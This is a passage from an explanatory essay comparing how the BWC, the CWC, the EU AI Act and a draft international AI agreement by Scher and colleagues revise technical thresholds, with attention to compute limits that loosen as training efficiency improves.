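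An understanding can also only interpret the treaty's existing text, so no statement about Article I could provide the BWC with inspectors. It does not automatically change national criminal law either, so a court may acquit someone whose conduct is covered only by a conference declaration.

Even the wording of these declarations can be ambiguous. In 2011 and 2016 the parties encouraged each other to report "biannually" on their scientific cooperation, a word that in English can mean twice a year or every two years. In August 2026 delegates checked the versions in the other five official languages and found that all of them meant every two years, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

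### The working group and the 2027 review conference

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the decisions of the 2022 review conference. The conference set up the group to strengthen the BWC and gave it seven topics, including compliance and verification. It also decided to develop two permanent mechanisms. One would support scientific cooperation for peaceful purposes. The other would review developments in science and technology and could set up temporary groups on particular subjects. Under the text agreed in August 2026, the review mechanism would report to the parties every year, with a compilation for each review conference. The parties would therefore hear about a new kind of agent within a year or so, but they would still have to decide together what to do about it.

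Verification is much further off. The draft provides for another group to discuss it, and in August the United States was still questioning references to legally binding measures. The parties also disagree about export restrictions, who may pay into a cooperation fund, and whether the new bodies must work by consensus.

The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. By the end of August, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, some of it only informally. All of this could still be lost, because the group works by consensus and agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". The group's chair has suggested that the 2027 conference may need to put some decisions into effect immediately, since the next is not due until 2032.

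### Advice from scientists and rulings by officials

Scientists often anticipate a borderline case long before governments act on it. In 2003 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered it unlikely that anyone would find chemicals acting on the central nervous system with enough margin between a disabling dose and a dangerous one. The parties did not adopt their understanding on aerosols until 2021. Part of the delay came from unsettled vocabulary. Switzerland defined "incapacitants" in 2008 and then defined "incapacitating chemical agents" differently in 2013. In 2014 Australia proposed the term "CNS-acting chemicals" because it thought the existing terminology was limiting the debate.

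The board can only advise. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice*, a pronouncement by an expert body set up under a treaty may lead to an agreement among the parties, but a state's silence should not be presumed to mean it has accepted the pronouncement. So a government does not become bound by a scientific report just by ignoring it.

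Officials settle many smaller questions because someone has to. When the Novichok entries were about to take effect, the OPCW's staff noticed that the CWC sets no deadlines for declaring a laboratory that is already working with a newly listed chemical. A declared laboratory must normally give 180 days' notice of relevant changes, which would have meant stopping work for half a year. In *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), the staff announced that they would accept notice by 2 October 2020 while the work continued. For laboratories not yet declared, they got the same date by applying the existing rules on yearly plans.

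This guidance was sensible and apparently uncontroversial. Such guidance works when the parties trust the staff and little is at stake. If a treaty body used the same method to announce that distillation counts as training, the decision would be much more contentious, because some companies would lose their business model.

### Moving an AI threshold

Scher and colleagues expect their thresholds to need changing once the agreement is running, so they give its officials unusual power. The Director-General may change the computation thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days. After that, the change lasts only if the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would be the Council's first members, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join, but they argue that an agreement responds fastest when few parties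 have to consent to a change.

The EU has a slower version. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by *delegated act*, a measure that adjusts non-essential parts of a law without new legislation. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The change then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power.

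As of April 2026, the Commission had not used this power to change the threshold. It has relied instead on guidelines, such as those on which models count as general-purpose. Guidelines need no approval from Parliament or the Council, but they do not bind the courts.

| Route | Time needed | Who decides | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC main text | Probably years; never used | A majority of all parties, then ratification | Any party |
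| CWC schedules | About a year; 600 days for the Novichoks | Executive Council, then the conference if a party objects | More than a third of those voting at the conference |
| BWC understanding | Up to five years until the next conference | All parties present, by consensus | Any party present |
| Statement by the OPCW's Director-General | Sixteen days for the frog toxin | One official | Nobody, but states can reject his reading |
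| Scher draft | Immediate, then approval after thirty days | Director-General, then Executive Council | The United States or China |
| EU delegated act | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it | Commission | Parliament or Council |

Updating the boundary quickly matters more for computation than for chemicals because a fixed computation threshold loosens as methods improve. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a threshold loosens by about 20% in thirty days and roughly threefold in six months. In the 600 days it took to list the Novichoks, it would loosen by a factor of 44.

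Deadlock also does more harm under a numerical limit than under a general ban. While the CWC's parties argued about the schedules, the treaty's general ban covered every chemical in both proposals. If the parties to a treaty with a numerical limit cannot agree on a new figure, the old one permits stronger models each month, and a government that benefits from this can block any revision by refusing consent.

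That makes the veto in the Scher draft its weakest point. Russia could delay the Novichok listing but could not stop it, because a two-thirds vote would have overridden its objection. Under the draft, if the Director-General lowered the limit after a Chinese or American laboratory found a much more efficient method, that laboratory's country could restore the old limit a month later. But neither country would be likely to join an agreement that let others outvote it on something this valuable, so the veto may be necessary to have the two most important members.

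Other countries would get little in return. An official's decision could make an Indian company's work illegal overnight, and India would have no vote on whether the decision lasted. The CWC is fairer in this respect, since any party can object and send a change to the full conference. An AI agreement could combine the two by letting a change take effect at once and giving every party the right to demand a vote on it afterwards.

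A temporary power is also much safer for lowering a limit than for raising it. A facility with 10,000 H100 chips at full speed could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in twelve days. If an official raised the limit to that level for a month and the Council then refused to confirm the change, a developer that had trained a model in the meantime would still have it.

### Thresholds that change automatically

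A treaty could avoid these votes by including a formula that lowers the threshold automatically, so that nobody could loosen the treaty just by blocking a decision. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ / *g*ⁿ after *n* years to keep the same level of capability out of reach.

The objection is that states will not accept obligations they cannot foresee. Legislatures ratify a particular text, and an open-ended power to change it transfers their authority to foreign officials. Russia made this kind of complaint about the 2021 decision on CNS-acting chemicals. The CWC's drafters addressed the concern by limiting the simple route for changes to technical matters. The parties have used that route to relax a rule, for saxitoxin. Adding a chemical to a schedule does not change what counts as a chemical weapon, whereas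 changing the threshold in the Scher draft would change what is banned.

Under the formula, the limit after five years would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP if *g* is 3, which is below the level at which the Scher draft now begins monitoring. If *g* is 10, it would be 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed reaches in under three hours. A government that signed a treaty about giant data centres would end up policing individual researchers. Estimates of *g* are also so uncertain that the treaty would need to name someone to measure it, and that person's judgement would then determine the limit.

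The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a partial precedent. Its parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them if two-thirds agree, including majorities of both developed and developing countries. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. Governments accepted in advance that existing limits might tighten, but kept control over what the treaty covered. Similarly, they might accept a falling computation threshold more readily than a power to redraw the boundaries of restricted research, since nobody can quantify how far those boundaries might move.

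A fixed schedule would be easier to foresee than one tied to measurements. If the limit halved every year, with a floor of 10²², it would be about 3 × 10²² after five years, and every parliament could work that out before voting. Stopping a reduction could require a two-thirds vote, so that the limit would keep falling if the parties deadlocked. If methods improved more than twofold a year, as most estimates suggest, the schedule would fall behind, and the parties would still need an emergency power to lower the limit faster.
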